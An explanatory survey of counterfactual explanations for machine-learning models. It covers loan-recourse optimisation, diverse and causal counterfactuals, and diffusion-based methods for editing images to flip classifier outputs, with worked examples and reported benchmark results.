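# Counterfactual explanations for classifiers and visual question answering, and their use in training robust models

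## What is a counterfactual explanation, and how is one computed?

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of an input, such as a loan application, a sentence or a photograph, for which a machine-learning model would have given a different output. The model is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. Researchers use these explanations to find out which features of an input affect a model's output, and organisations can use them to show people why an automated decision went against them. Researchers also add changed inputs to training data, hoping that the resulting models will rely less on accidental patterns.

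In the standard example of a counterfactual explanation, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank adds that it would have offered the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, where they proposed using such explanations for automated decisions. Lawyers were then disputing whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of these decisions, since only a non-binding recital mentions one. Wachter and colleagues argued that there is no binding right, but proposed that organisations offer counterfactuals anyway, because they can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time without knowing how the model works internally.

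They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had different values *and all other variables stayed the same*. Many changes could produce the other score, and an ideal explanation alters as little as possible. The nearest forerunner they found in machine learning was a method by Martens and Provost that removes words from a web page until a classifier stops labelling it "adult". It could not add words or handle quantities such as income.

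### The search for the nearest change

Write x for the original input (the factual), x′ for the changed one, f for the model and y′ for the output that the applicant wants. The task is then an optimisation:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here d is a distance, a rule for how large a change counts as. When f is a neural network the condition is awkward to impose directly, so Wachter and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

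min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures the gap between the model's output for x′ and the output the applicant wants. The distance term grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the distance. In practice, one solves for x′ with some λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

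The search for a counterfactual uses nearly the same method as training a network, except that the optimiser adjusts the input instead of the network's weights. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser able to train the model seems to work equally well for the search. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that no small step improves although a better one exists elsewhere, so they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

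This version needs the model's gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. The applicant doesn't need to see inside the model, but whoever computes the explanation needs some access to it. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so they need other search methods. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods and sorts them into six families: gradient descent; exact solvers for logical or integer constraints; searches inside the compressed representation that a generative model has learned; searches on a simple stand-in model fitted around the factual; trial and error that uses only the model's outputs; and routes towards real cases in the training data that already have the desired class.

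### How the distance decides the advice

Suppose a bank computes

score = 2 × income + savings − 10

with both amounts in units of 10,000 dollars, and lends when the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 scores 6 + 2 − 10 = −2, and the bank refuses. All the points that score exactly zero lie on a straight line, and the counterfactual is whichever of them is nearest to (3, 2).

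In straight-line distance, the shortest path to a line is at right angles to it, which here means two parts income to one part savings. A step of (2t, t) adds 5t to the score, so t = 0.4 closes the gap of 2. The counterfactual is (3.8, 2.4), which means earning 8,000 dollars more and saving 4,000 dollars more. The penalty form gradually approaches the same point. With the squared straight-line distance as d, the best x′ still scores −0.33 when λ is 1 and −0.04 when λ is 10, so λ has to keep rising.

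If we instead measure a change by adding up the changes in each feature, moving to (3.8, 2.4) is a change of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. But a unit of income adds 2 to the score and a unit of savings adds only 1, so changing income alone requires a smaller total change. That gives (4, 2), a change of 1, and the applicant now learns that she should earn 10,000 dollars more, with no mention of savings.

The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend can give a third answer. It divides the size of the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of people's values from the median, and adds up the results. A given change therefore counts for less in a feature that varies more between people. If the savings of the bank's applicants spread three times as widely as their incomes, the nearest point becomes (3, 4), and the advice is to save another 20,000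 dollars and leave income alone. The model and the refusal are the same in all three cases, and only the choice of distance changes the advice.

The same effect appears in real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. One Black student had a GPA of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With plain squared distance, the search raised the GPA to 5.3, on a scale that usually ends at 4, and barely changed the exam score. This happened because plain squared distance treats a point of GPA the same as a point on the exam, even though exam scores have a far wider range. With their recommended distance, the GPA stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5. The search had also produced meaningless values for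 race, such as −0.3, where the data allow only 0 or 1. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. For this student, that result changed race to white under every distance they tried, so the prediction depended on race.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Five criteria for counterfactuals recur in the literature. *Validity* is the share of proposed inputs for which the model gives the desired output. *Proximity* is how close a counterfactual is to the factual. *Sparsity* concerns how many features change. The counterfactual (4, 2) changes one feature, while (3.8, 2.4) changes two. *Plausibility* is how closely a counterfactual resembles real cases, which Ahmed and colleagues measure as its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data. *Diversity* applies to a set of counterfactuals and is usually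 measured as the average distance between its members.

Sparsity and proximity can conflict, as the loan example shows. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) give an example with images in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*. If a classifier places a portrait right on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that flips the classification may be spread faintly across unrelated pixels. Bender and colleagues prefer a larger change to the mouth alone, which would mean something to a viewer.

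Plausibility depends the most on information from outside the model, because a classifier returns an output for any combination of values, including ones that never occur. For tabular data, one can limit each feature to the range seen in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did in a diabetes example. For images, Bender and colleagues also require x′ to lie on the data manifold, the set of inputs that look like real data, and enforcing this requires a generative image model. Without such a condition, the same search tends to return adversarial examples, in which changes that people barely notice or find meaningless alter the output.

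No method does best on every criterion. Ahmed and colleagues compared methods on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. With a linear model, Wachter's method changed one feature out of seven and moved the inputs by 0.162 on average. CFVAE, which draws its counterfactuals from a generative model of the data, moved them about ten times as far and changed nearly four features. But its counterfactuals were much closer to real people in the data, with an average distance of 0.003 from their five nearest neighbours, compared with 0.027 for Wachter's method. These averages come from at most 50 defendants per setting, so small differences between methods mean little, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

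These measures may not capture what an applicant cares about. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, gave 20 crowd workers pairs of counterfactuals for rejected loan applications and asked which they found more acceptable. Standard proximity matched the workers' choices in 63.81% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The researchers also tried a weighted distance, which multiplies each feature's change by a number for how hard it is to make. With weights the researchers chose themselves, it matched only 36.29% of choices. Participants disagreed with those weights and with one another. One, for example, would rather have moved from a private to a government job than asked for a smaller loan. In a second study, with 41 participants, a model with weights learned for each person, plus a limit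 on how large a change that person would accept, predicted 84.37% of the choices. The applications were invented and nobody had to act on the advice, so the figures reflect only stated preferences, but they suggest that no single distance will suit everyone.

### Several counterfactuals at once

One response is to offer a choice. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a method, DiCE, that searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together. It minimises

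(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The first two terms extend Wachter's penalty form to a set. The one difference is that yloss falls to zero once the model's output is safely past the threshold for approval. If the loss kept pulling the output towards complete certainty, the applicant would have to change more than approval requires.

The diversity term has a minus sign, so a more varied set lowers the total. It is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + their distance). For two counterfactuals, this is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is 0 when they coincide and approaches 1 as they move apart. In the loan example, with total change as the distance, (4, 2) and (3.8, 2.4) are 0.6 apart and have a diversity of 0.61. The pair (4, 2) and (3, 4) are 3 apart and have a diversity of 0.94, and they let the applicant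 choose between earning more and saving more.

The formula leaves out sparsity because a count of changed features has no useful gradient for gradient descent. Mothilal and colleagues instead increase sparsity after the optimization by resetting numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as the classifier still gives the desired output. The user can also freeze features or restrict their range.

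They tested DiCE on four datasets about income, credit and bail, generating up to ten counterfactuals for each of 500 inputs. Nearly all the results were valid and distinct. Repeating a search for single counterfactuals from random starting points worked less well as the number grew, and on the bail data most of its ten results were duplicates or invalid. The variety in DiCE's counterfactuals makes them less close to the input, since they cannot all lie at the nearest point. DiCE is also slow. Ahmed and colleagues tested it on COMPAS and a credit dataset, using a linear model and a small neural network. Its results were always valid, but it took between four and six minutes for at most 50 people. Wachter's method took less than a second on the linear models and about 40 seconds on the networks, where it succeeded for only 70 to 74% of people.

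### From explanation to advice

One input in the income data was a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. DiCE generated counterfactuals for which the model predicted an income above $50,000. One gave her a professional degree, a 57-hour week and a marriage. Another made her 65, married and male, with a master's degree. These counterfactuals show that the model's output varies with age, sex and marital status, but nobody could take them as advice. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriage to a correlation in the data between being married and earning more. They propose filtering out counterfactuals that break known causal rules, such as one that gives a person a higher degree at a lower age.

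The applicant wants *algorithmic recourse*, a way to act that will reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual explanation shows people where they need to get to, but not how to get there. A classifier has learned which features go together with repayment, but not what happens to a person's savings when her income rises, and advice on how to act depends on such effects.

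Their own loan example makes the difference concrete. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model lends if salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. Changing one feature at a time, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But suppose people in her world save 30% of their salary. What a raise would do for her then follows in three steps, which Karimi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

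1. *Abduction* works out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance has some other source.
2. *Action* sets the salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. *Prediction* recomputes whatever depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Salary plus five times the balance is now exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 was enough, instead of the $25,000 given in the explanation. By their measure, the raise also takes about half as much effort as putting another $5,000 in the bank.

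Advice can also fail in the opposite direction. A counterfactual may recommend planting rice at a higher altitude with every other feature unchanged, but a hundred metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the predicted yield may not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the listed features is guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others. They also compared the two kinds of advice for 50 people whom a model had rejected on German credit data. Advice taken directly from the nearest counterfactual required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. It provably never requires less effort if the causal model is correct, but the size of the difference depends on a causal diagram that the researchers supplied and equations that they fitted by linear regression.

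Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left out causal models, which are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. One use of counterfactuals doesn't need them. An applicant checking whether the bank holds wrong figures about her can treat the features as independent, because a typing error in her income does not change her recorded savings. The disagreement is therefore largely about purpose. A counterfactual without a causal model is enough for auditing a decision, but someone planning the next two years needs to know what effects her actions will have.

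A loan applicant who follows a counterfactual's advice may still be refused if the bank has changed its model. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to produce counterfactuals that still work after such a change. They tried each method's counterfactuals on a neural network trained on one set of German credit data, then on a network trained on a revised set. The share that worked on both ranged from 34% to 100%, depending on the method.

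### Three meanings of one word

"Counterfactual" now has three uses that are easy to confuse, and the changed loan application (4, 2) can illustrate all of them. As a *counterfactual explanation*, it is a claim about the bank's model, which we can check by running the model. The score is zero, so the bank lends. The claim is true whether or not the model makes good lending decisions.

A *counterfactual sample* is a changed input that someone adds to training data with a label such as "will repay". The label has to match the input's true class, which the model's output cannot establish. A person or another model, called the teacher, has to determine whether the change altered that class. A developer who copies the old model's output as the label trains the new model on the old one's errors.

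In a causal model, a counterfactual is what would have happened to this particular applicant if her income had been 40,000 dollars. Her savings would probably have grown too, so (4, 2) may describe a situation she could never have been in. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE use the model trained on the data, whereas Pearl's counterfactuals come from a model of how the data arise. Karimi and colleagues think "contrastive" would be a better name for explanations like DiCE's, but "counterfactual" is still the usual term.

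### Spurious features, and three settings beyond loans

A spurious feature occurs with a label in the training data without making the label correct, unlike a causal feature, such as hair colour for the label "blond". Few blond people in collections of celebrity portraits are men, so a classifier can score well by treating signs of a person's sex as evidence of hair colour. A counterfactual search can reveal this. In an example from Bender and colleagues, the output changes from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair darkens, and also when the person acquires a beard. They suggest using such images as additional training data, which could make a model rely less on the beard. Other researchers have tried the same with edited texts.

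A model with this kind of reliance can still score well on ordinary tests, because test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same accidental link. An out-of-distribution test uses data distributed differently from the training data, such as portraits in which as many men as women are blond. Here, a robust model is one that stays accurate when the link between spurious features and labels changes, which is a separate property from resistance to adversarial attack.

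In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "How many dogs are there?", and answers in words. The wording of the question can act as a spurious feature. For example, if "2" is the most common answer to "how many" questions in the training data, a model can often answer correctly without using the image. A counterfactual in VQA may change the image, the question or both.

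A recommender system ranks films, products or articles for a user, usually based on what that user and others have chosen before. A counterfactual explanation shows how removing or altering part of this input history would change the recommendations. For example, if you had not bought the tent, the shop would not have shown you the camping stove.

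## How is a counterfactual image made for an image classifier?

A loan application has a few features that each mean something to the applicant, whereas a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 49,152 numbers that individually mean nothing to a viewer. The search from the loan example can still follow the classifier's gradient in all of these numbers until the output changes, but the resulting image usually looks the same as the original, apart from some faint noise.

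A simplified classifier shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of a portrait's 49,152 values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and labels the portrait "smiling" if the sum is above zero. We shift each value by 0.004, roughly one of 256 brightness levels, in whichever direction raises the sum. This adds 49,152 × 0.01 × 0.004, or almost 2, so a portrait that scored −1.9 is now labeled "smiling", although nobody could see a difference. If we change only the 1,000 values around the mouth, each must move by 0.19, which is easy to see, and the straight-line distance from the original is about seven times as large. A search for the nearest counterfactual therefore returns the invisible change.

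Such a change makes the portrait an adversarial example. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, give the formula for a standard attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of this kind. One solution is to explain only classifiers trained to resist adversarial attack, because following their gradients does produce changes that people recognise. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Feature*, trace the first counterfactual methods for images to this idea. But such classifiers are often much less accurate, and explaining one doesn't explain the ordinary classifier that an organisation actually uses. Most methods leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the search to realistic images.

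### Regions from another photograph

The simplest restriction is to use only pieces of real photographs. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) start with a query image and a "distractor", a photograph that the classifier puts in a different class. They look for a region of the distractor that, when pasted over a region of the query, pushes the output towards the distractor's class. For two species of bird, the result might be the head of one on the body of the other. The search only chooses which regions to use, so it cannot add noise of its own.

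This procedure doesn't require the two regions to correspond, so a patch of wing may replace the beak. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) require both regions to show the same part of the object, and they draw on several distractors instead of one. On three datasets of closely related categories, their explanations matched parts 27% more consistently than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times as fast. The output is still a collage, so it can show a local difference such as a beak, but it can't easily show the same face ten years older, because age affects the whole picture.

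### Searching inside a generative model

A generative model can draw new images instead of reusing old ones. Many such models include a decoder, D, which turns a fairly short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. After finding the code for a given photograph, one can search over codes instead of pixels:

min over z′: λ · loss(f(D(z′)), y′) + d(z′, z)

This is the penalty form from the loan example with a decoder in front of the classifier. Every candidate is now an image the decoder can generate, and a decoder trained on faces mostly generates faces. DiVE (Rodriguez et al., 2021) is one such method. Others use invertible models, in which every image has exactly one code.

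A counterfactual can be no better than the images the decoder produces. According to Oueslati and colleagues, variational autoencoders tend to produce blurry images and generative adversarial networks are often unstable to train; both are types of generative model. On CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, at 256 by 256 pixels, a face-recognition network matched only 35.7% of DiVE's smile counterfactuals to the original person, compared with 96.7% for DiME, an early diffusion method. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) collected these results from earlier papers. If the person changes along with the smile, a viewer can't tell which change affected the classifier.

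### How diffusion works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To train one, developers mix each training image x with random noise ε:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

The number a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over a series of steps, so the image gradually disappears. A network receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and goes through the steps backwards, each time removing a little of the predicted noise and adding a smaller amount of fresh noise.

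To edit an existing photograph, one adds noise only part of the way, for example up to step 60 of 200, and then removes it again. The broad layout survives the noise, but the network has to fill in the details, and here the classifier can influence what it fills in. At each backward step, the network predicts an average μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. Classifier guidance shifts the average:

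guided average = μ − Σ · g

Here g is the gradient of a loss that falls as the image approaches the target class. The diffusion model makes the image more realistic, while the gradient moves it towards "smiling".

Partial noising helps keep the change small, but it also limits what can change. Wang and colleagues, who work on video, note that the later, less noisy steps mostly determine local texture. These methods are therefore better at changing a mouth or a hair colour than a pose or a movement.

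The classifier learned from clean photographs, so its gradient on a half-noised image is unreliable. Diffusion methods differ mainly in how they get around this problem.

### DiME, ACE and FastDiME

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which needs no retraining of the classifier or the diffusion model. At every step it does the following:

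1. It takes the current noisy image and runs the ordinary, unguided diffusion process to the end, which gives a clean image.
2. It computes a loss on the clean image. One term measures how far the classifier is from the target class. Two others measure the distance from the original photograph, pixel by pixel and in the features of an image-recognition network.
3. It takes the gradient of this loss with respect to the clean image, divides it by √a, and uses the result as g in the next guided step.

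The two distance terms keep the change small. The classification term starts with a weight of 8, and DiME tries 10 and then 15 if the output has not flipped. Most of the computation is in step 1, because a run that starts at denoising step 60 has to finish the denoising from step 59, then again from step 58, and so on. This adds up to about 1,800 passes through the network for one counterfactual.

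ACE, which the same researchers presented in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), starts from an adversarial attack and filters it. The attack changes the pixels of an image x′, but the classifier receives F(x′), a version of x′ that the diffusion model has partly noised and then denoised. Denoising erases faint, high-frequency patterns, so these patterns do little to change the classifier's output. The gradient must pass back through the classifier and then every denoising step to reach x′. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, describe the diffusion model as a regulariser, which keeps an optimiser away from unwanted solutions.

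ACE penalises the distance between x′ and the original image during the attack. Afterwards, it marks the areas where the two images differ most and restores the original everywhere else. An inpainting method called RePaint redraws the marked areas so that they blend in with their surroundings. The resulting changes are compact, but backpropagating through the whole denoising chain at every iteration takes a lot of time and memory. Restoring and redrawing parts of the image after the attack can also undo some of what the attack achieved.

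FastDiME keeps DiME's procedure but replaces its most expensive part. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), Weng, Pegios and colleagues estimate the clean image in one step by solving the noising equation for x:

clean image ≈ (noisy image − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a

If a pixel has the value 0.5, a is 0.64 and the random noise is 1, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the network predicts noise of 0.9 instead of 1, the estimate is (1 − 0.54) / 0.8 = 0.575, which is close to the true value. The errors grow as a gets smaller, because the formula divides by √a. Using this estimate makes the number of network passes rise in proportion to the number of steps instead of its square. FastDiME also builds a mask during the process from the areas where the current estimate differs from the original, and keeps everything outside it unchanged.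 Weng and colleagues needed local edits because they wanted to remove small features, such as medical devices, from images. They also warn that inpainting can in principle change the class back, and they avoid this by applying their mask while the classifier is still guiding the process.

DVCE, which Augustin and colleagues published in 2022, compares the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attack. If the angle between the two is too large, it corrects the first gradient by projecting it into a cone around the second, as *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) describes. This gives clearer pictures, but Wang and colleagues object that the edits then also depend on the second classifier, so they may no longer reflect how the classifier under study works. The objection is reasonable because the finished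 picture doesn't show which classifier a change came from.

### Measuring the quality of the images

Researchers usually test these methods on portraits from CelebA, whose labels cover 40 attributes such as smiling, age and hair colour. The *flip rate* is the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class, and so corresponds to validity for tabular data. Other common measures concern the images:

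- *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID) measures realism. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the averages and the spread of these features between the counterfactuals and real photographs. Lower is better.
- *Split FID* (sFID) corrects for an advantage that counterfactuals have. Most of their pixels come unchanged from the photographs they are compared with, which lowers FID. For sFID, researchers make counterfactuals from one half of the photographs and compare them with the other half.
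- *Face verification accuracy* is the share of counterfactuals that a face-recognition network accepts as the same person.
- *Mean number of attributes changed* counts how many labelled attributes differ between a portrait and its counterfactual.

There are also measures of how far the classifier's output moves and of whether attributes change together as they do in the training data. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, give these results for changing smiles on CelebA:

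| Method | FID | Same person (%) | Attributes changed | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | 29.4 | 97.3 | – | – |
| DiME | 3.17 | 98.3 | 3.72 | 97.2 |
| ACE (version with sparse changes) | 1.27 | 99.9 | 2.94 | 97.6 |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 99.8 | 3.12 | 99.0 |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 100.0 | 2.78 | 100.0 |
| FiRe | 0.69 | 100.0 | 1.71 | 100.0 |

FID drops sharply from DiVE to the diffusion methods, and the differences among the diffusion methods are small. FastDiME scores worse than DiME on realism, as expected given its rougher clean images. These results are for smiles on aligned portraits, which are an easy case. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Guo and colleagues report that DiME never changed the classifier's output from sorrel horse to zebra, while FastDiME succeeded 14% of the time and ACE between 47% and 81%, depending on its distance measure.

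### Where the edit may go, and at what noise level

Several recent methods control the location of the edit more tightly. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) fixes a region in advance and lets the diffusion model repaint only that region. A user can draw the region by hand, for example to test whether changing only the eyes is enough to change the classifier's prediction. But the region can't grow or shrink as the image changes.

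MaskDiME recomputes the region it edits at every step. It makes a one-step estimate of the clean image, as FastDiME does, and then finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest (the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for age). Only these pixels of the noisy image receive the guided update. MaskDiME resets the rest to the original photograph, noised to match that step. A smaller mask, covering a quarter or half of the selected pixels, limits which parts of the clean image estimate can change before it goes to the classifier.

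Guo and colleagues tested what each part of MaskDiME contributes. When they changed DiME only by replacing its nested denoising with the one-step estimate, just 55.2% of smiles flipped, and FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76. Making the gradient eight times as strong flipped all of them but left visible artefacts, with an FID of 15.94. Adding a fixed mask lowered the FID to 4.21, and the moving masks lowered it to 0.71. The one-step estimate therefore saves time but needs strong guidance, which in turn requires a mask. MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and used about a tenth of ACE's memory. Its flip rate on horses and zebras was 99.7%.

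FiRe edits the image at a single noise level instead of running backward through the noise levels. Zeng and colleagues argue that very noisy images allow large changes that are hard to confine, while nearly clean images hardly allow the necessary change. They therefore mix the photograph with noise once, in proportions of 60 to 40, and update the result up to 15 times. A separate network, trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single step, produces the picture for the classifier. Once an area is open to change, it stays open, so later updates can continue an unfinished edit. The guidance weakens as the image gets closer to the target class, and the process stops once the classifier gives that class a probability of 85%.

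In a comparison on CelebA-HQ without the masks, staying at one noise level flipped 95.2% of smiles with an FID of 19.13, while stepping down through the levels flipped 90.3% with an FID of 31.49. In the full method, using only 20% noise lowered the flip rate to 87.3%, and using 80% noise raised FID from 1.98 to 12.6. FiRe made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME. That time excludes training the clean-image network, which took more than 20 hours on four processors for CelebA, whereas MaskDiME can reuse existing diffusion models. The two methods come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Denmark.

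### Editing through text

TIME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie published in 2024, needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. It uses a text-to-image model to learn an artificial "word" for each class from images that the classifier has already sorted, then redraws the photograph using the word for the target class. Its results are weaker. In figures that Guo and colleagues collected for age on CelebA-HQ, TIME flipped the classifier's decision for 89.9% of portraits and kept the person recognisable in 79.3%, compared with 97.0% and 95.0% for DiME. Text also brings in outside knowledge. Wang and colleagues criticise another text-based method for naming the target class in its prompt, because the edit then partly reflects what the text-to-image model has learned about that class.

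### SCE: a smoother classifier, repainting and a lock

A diffusion model restricts the search to realistic images, but a classifier's output can still vary erratically among them. A small realistic change may flip the output for one image, while the same kind of change has no effect on most others. Bender and colleagues designed the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to avoid such isolated flips and to return several different explanations for each image.

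SCE first trains a surrogate, a second network that imitates the classifier's outputs. The training includes blends of two images and images altered by an adversarial attack, and the network's building blocks have no sharp corners. As a result, its gradient follows the classifier's broad trends and ignores most of the small bumps. SCE then searches as follows:

1. It adds noise to the current image, denoises it with the diffusion model, and passes the result to the surrogate. The gradient travels back through both, as in ACE, and changes the image.
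2. It blocks any part of this change that repeats an earlier counterfactual for the same photograph.
3. It uses RePaint to restore the original wherever the change is slight.
4. It checks the output of the real classifier, and stops if this has flipped.

ACE repaints once, after the search has finished, whereas SCE repaints at every step, so a change that works only with the help of faint alterations elsewhere never gets established. Bender and colleagues call the block in step 2 a lock. Suppose a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first counterfactual removes the bow tie. The lock then keeps the bow tie in place during the next search, which has to remove the hat or change the background. Earlier diffusion methods could only start again with different random noise, which might not produce a different counterfactual.

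Bender and colleagues tested the method on Square, an artificial dataset, removing one part at a time. Each image shows a grey square on a grey background, and the classifier has learned to use the brightness of the background instead of the square's. The full method flipped the classifier's prediction for every image. Without the surrogate, it flipped 2%. Without the diffusion model, it flipped 48.5%, and only 41.4% of these flips also worked on a separately trained copy of the classifier, compared with 96.1% for the full method. The diversity score fell from 95.5 to 7.4 without the lock, and just as far without the repainting, probably because the lock works partly through RePaint.

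The advantage was less uniform on photographs. For ordinary smiles, 98.0% of ACE's flips carried over to the copy, compared with 92.6% of SCE's. The researchers then added a small copyright tag to the portraits so that it correlated with smiling. With the tag, all of SCE's flips carried over, but only 55.9% of ACE's, 14.8% of FastDiME's and 12.4% of DiME's did. On tissue images from a cancer dataset, SCE flipped only 53% of inputs. SCE is also slow because every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the diffusion model.

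### DiDAE: one edit along a known direction

An overlapping team removed the search in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE). The method uses an encoder already trained on a very large number of images, such as OpenAI's CLIP, and keeps it frozen, meaning its weights don't change. The encoder turns an image into a vector z, a long list of numbers. The team trains a diffusion decoder to turn such vectors back into images.

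Next comes a dictionary, a set of directions v₁, v₂ and so on in the space of these vectors. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept. If the images have attribute labels, as in CelebA, a standard matrix calculation finds directions that line up with the labels. Without labels, one can take the directions in which the vectors vary most, or train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. Every image then has a coefficient c for each direction, such as how blond or how male the portrait is. A counterfactual takes one line of algebra:

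z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v

The new coefficient c′ is the highest value found in a set of validation images if raising the coefficient leads towards the other class, and the lowest if lowering it does. This direction is determined using a linear model that imitates the classifier.

Suppose a fair-haired woman has a coefficient of 0.4 for blondness and −0.5 for maleness, both coefficients range from −1 to 1, and the linear imitation computes

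score = 2 × blondness − maleness

She scores 1.3, so the imitation classifies her as blond. Lowering blondness to −1 gives a score of −1.5, and the decoder draws the same woman with dark hair. Raising maleness to 1 instead gives −0.2, and the decoder draws a fair-haired man, whom the imitation classifies as not blond. Each picture changes only one feature, which separates the causal feature from the spurious one. The shortest step to a score of zero would change both, lowering blondness by 0.52 and raising maleness by 0.26, as the shortest step in the loan example changed both income and savings. An earlier method, the diffusion autoencoder (DAE), moves in this combined direction, so its pictures mix the two features.

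The vector z leaves out much of the pose, layout and texture. To keep these, DiDAE first computes and stores the noise from which the decoder would produce the original photograph. Decoding this noise with the unchanged z returns the original exactly, and decoding it with z′ returns an edited version of the same picture. The procedure needs no gradients, and the stored noise can be reused for every further counterfactual of that photograph.

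### Speed and quality compared

Bender and colleagues compared DiDAE with five other methods on hair colour in CelebA. They had selected the training portraits so that a person's sex predicted the label "blond" in 98% of cases, and the resulting classifier relied on both sex and hair. Each method made two attempts per portrait. The scores are percentages, apart from speed:

| Method | Counterfactuals per second | Non-adversarial flip rate | Diversity | Sparsity |
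|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 15.6 | 53.6 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| DiME | 0.02 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 47.4 |
| ACE | 0.03 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 46.7 |
| FastDiME | 1.5 | 8.4 | 29.1 | 35.3 |
| SCE | 0.02 | 96.5 | 22.8 | 29.5 |
| DiDAE | 14.3 | 58.9 | 71.8 | 61.1 |

Speed is the number of counterfactuals a method produces per second on one Nvidia A100 processor. At these rates, DiDAE needs about 70 seconds for 1,000 counterfactuals, and SCE needs nearly 14 hours. Neither figure includes the time to train the generative model, which every method in the table requires.

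The *non-adversarial flip rate* is the share of portraits for which the better of the two attempts changes the prediction of both the classifier and a separately trained imitation of it. An edit that exploits a quirk of one network's weights will usually fail on the other. *Diversity* compares the two counterfactuals for the same portrait. A third network, the oracle, scores every picture for blondness and maleness, so each edit can be drawn as an arrow in a plane with these two axes. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 0 if both edits go in the same direction, and 1, or 100%, if one changes only blondness and the other only maleness. *Sparsity* is 100% when an edit moves along only one axis, and 0 when it moves equally along both.

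SCE's edits flipped both networks' predictions 96.5% of the time, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE's. This is partly because DiDAE changes one feature at a time. If the hair turns dark but the face is still a woman's, a classifier that uses both features receives conflicting evidence and may predict either class. An edit that flips both networks' predictions isn't necessarily meaningful, though, since SCE often flipped them by painting masks and textures onto faces.

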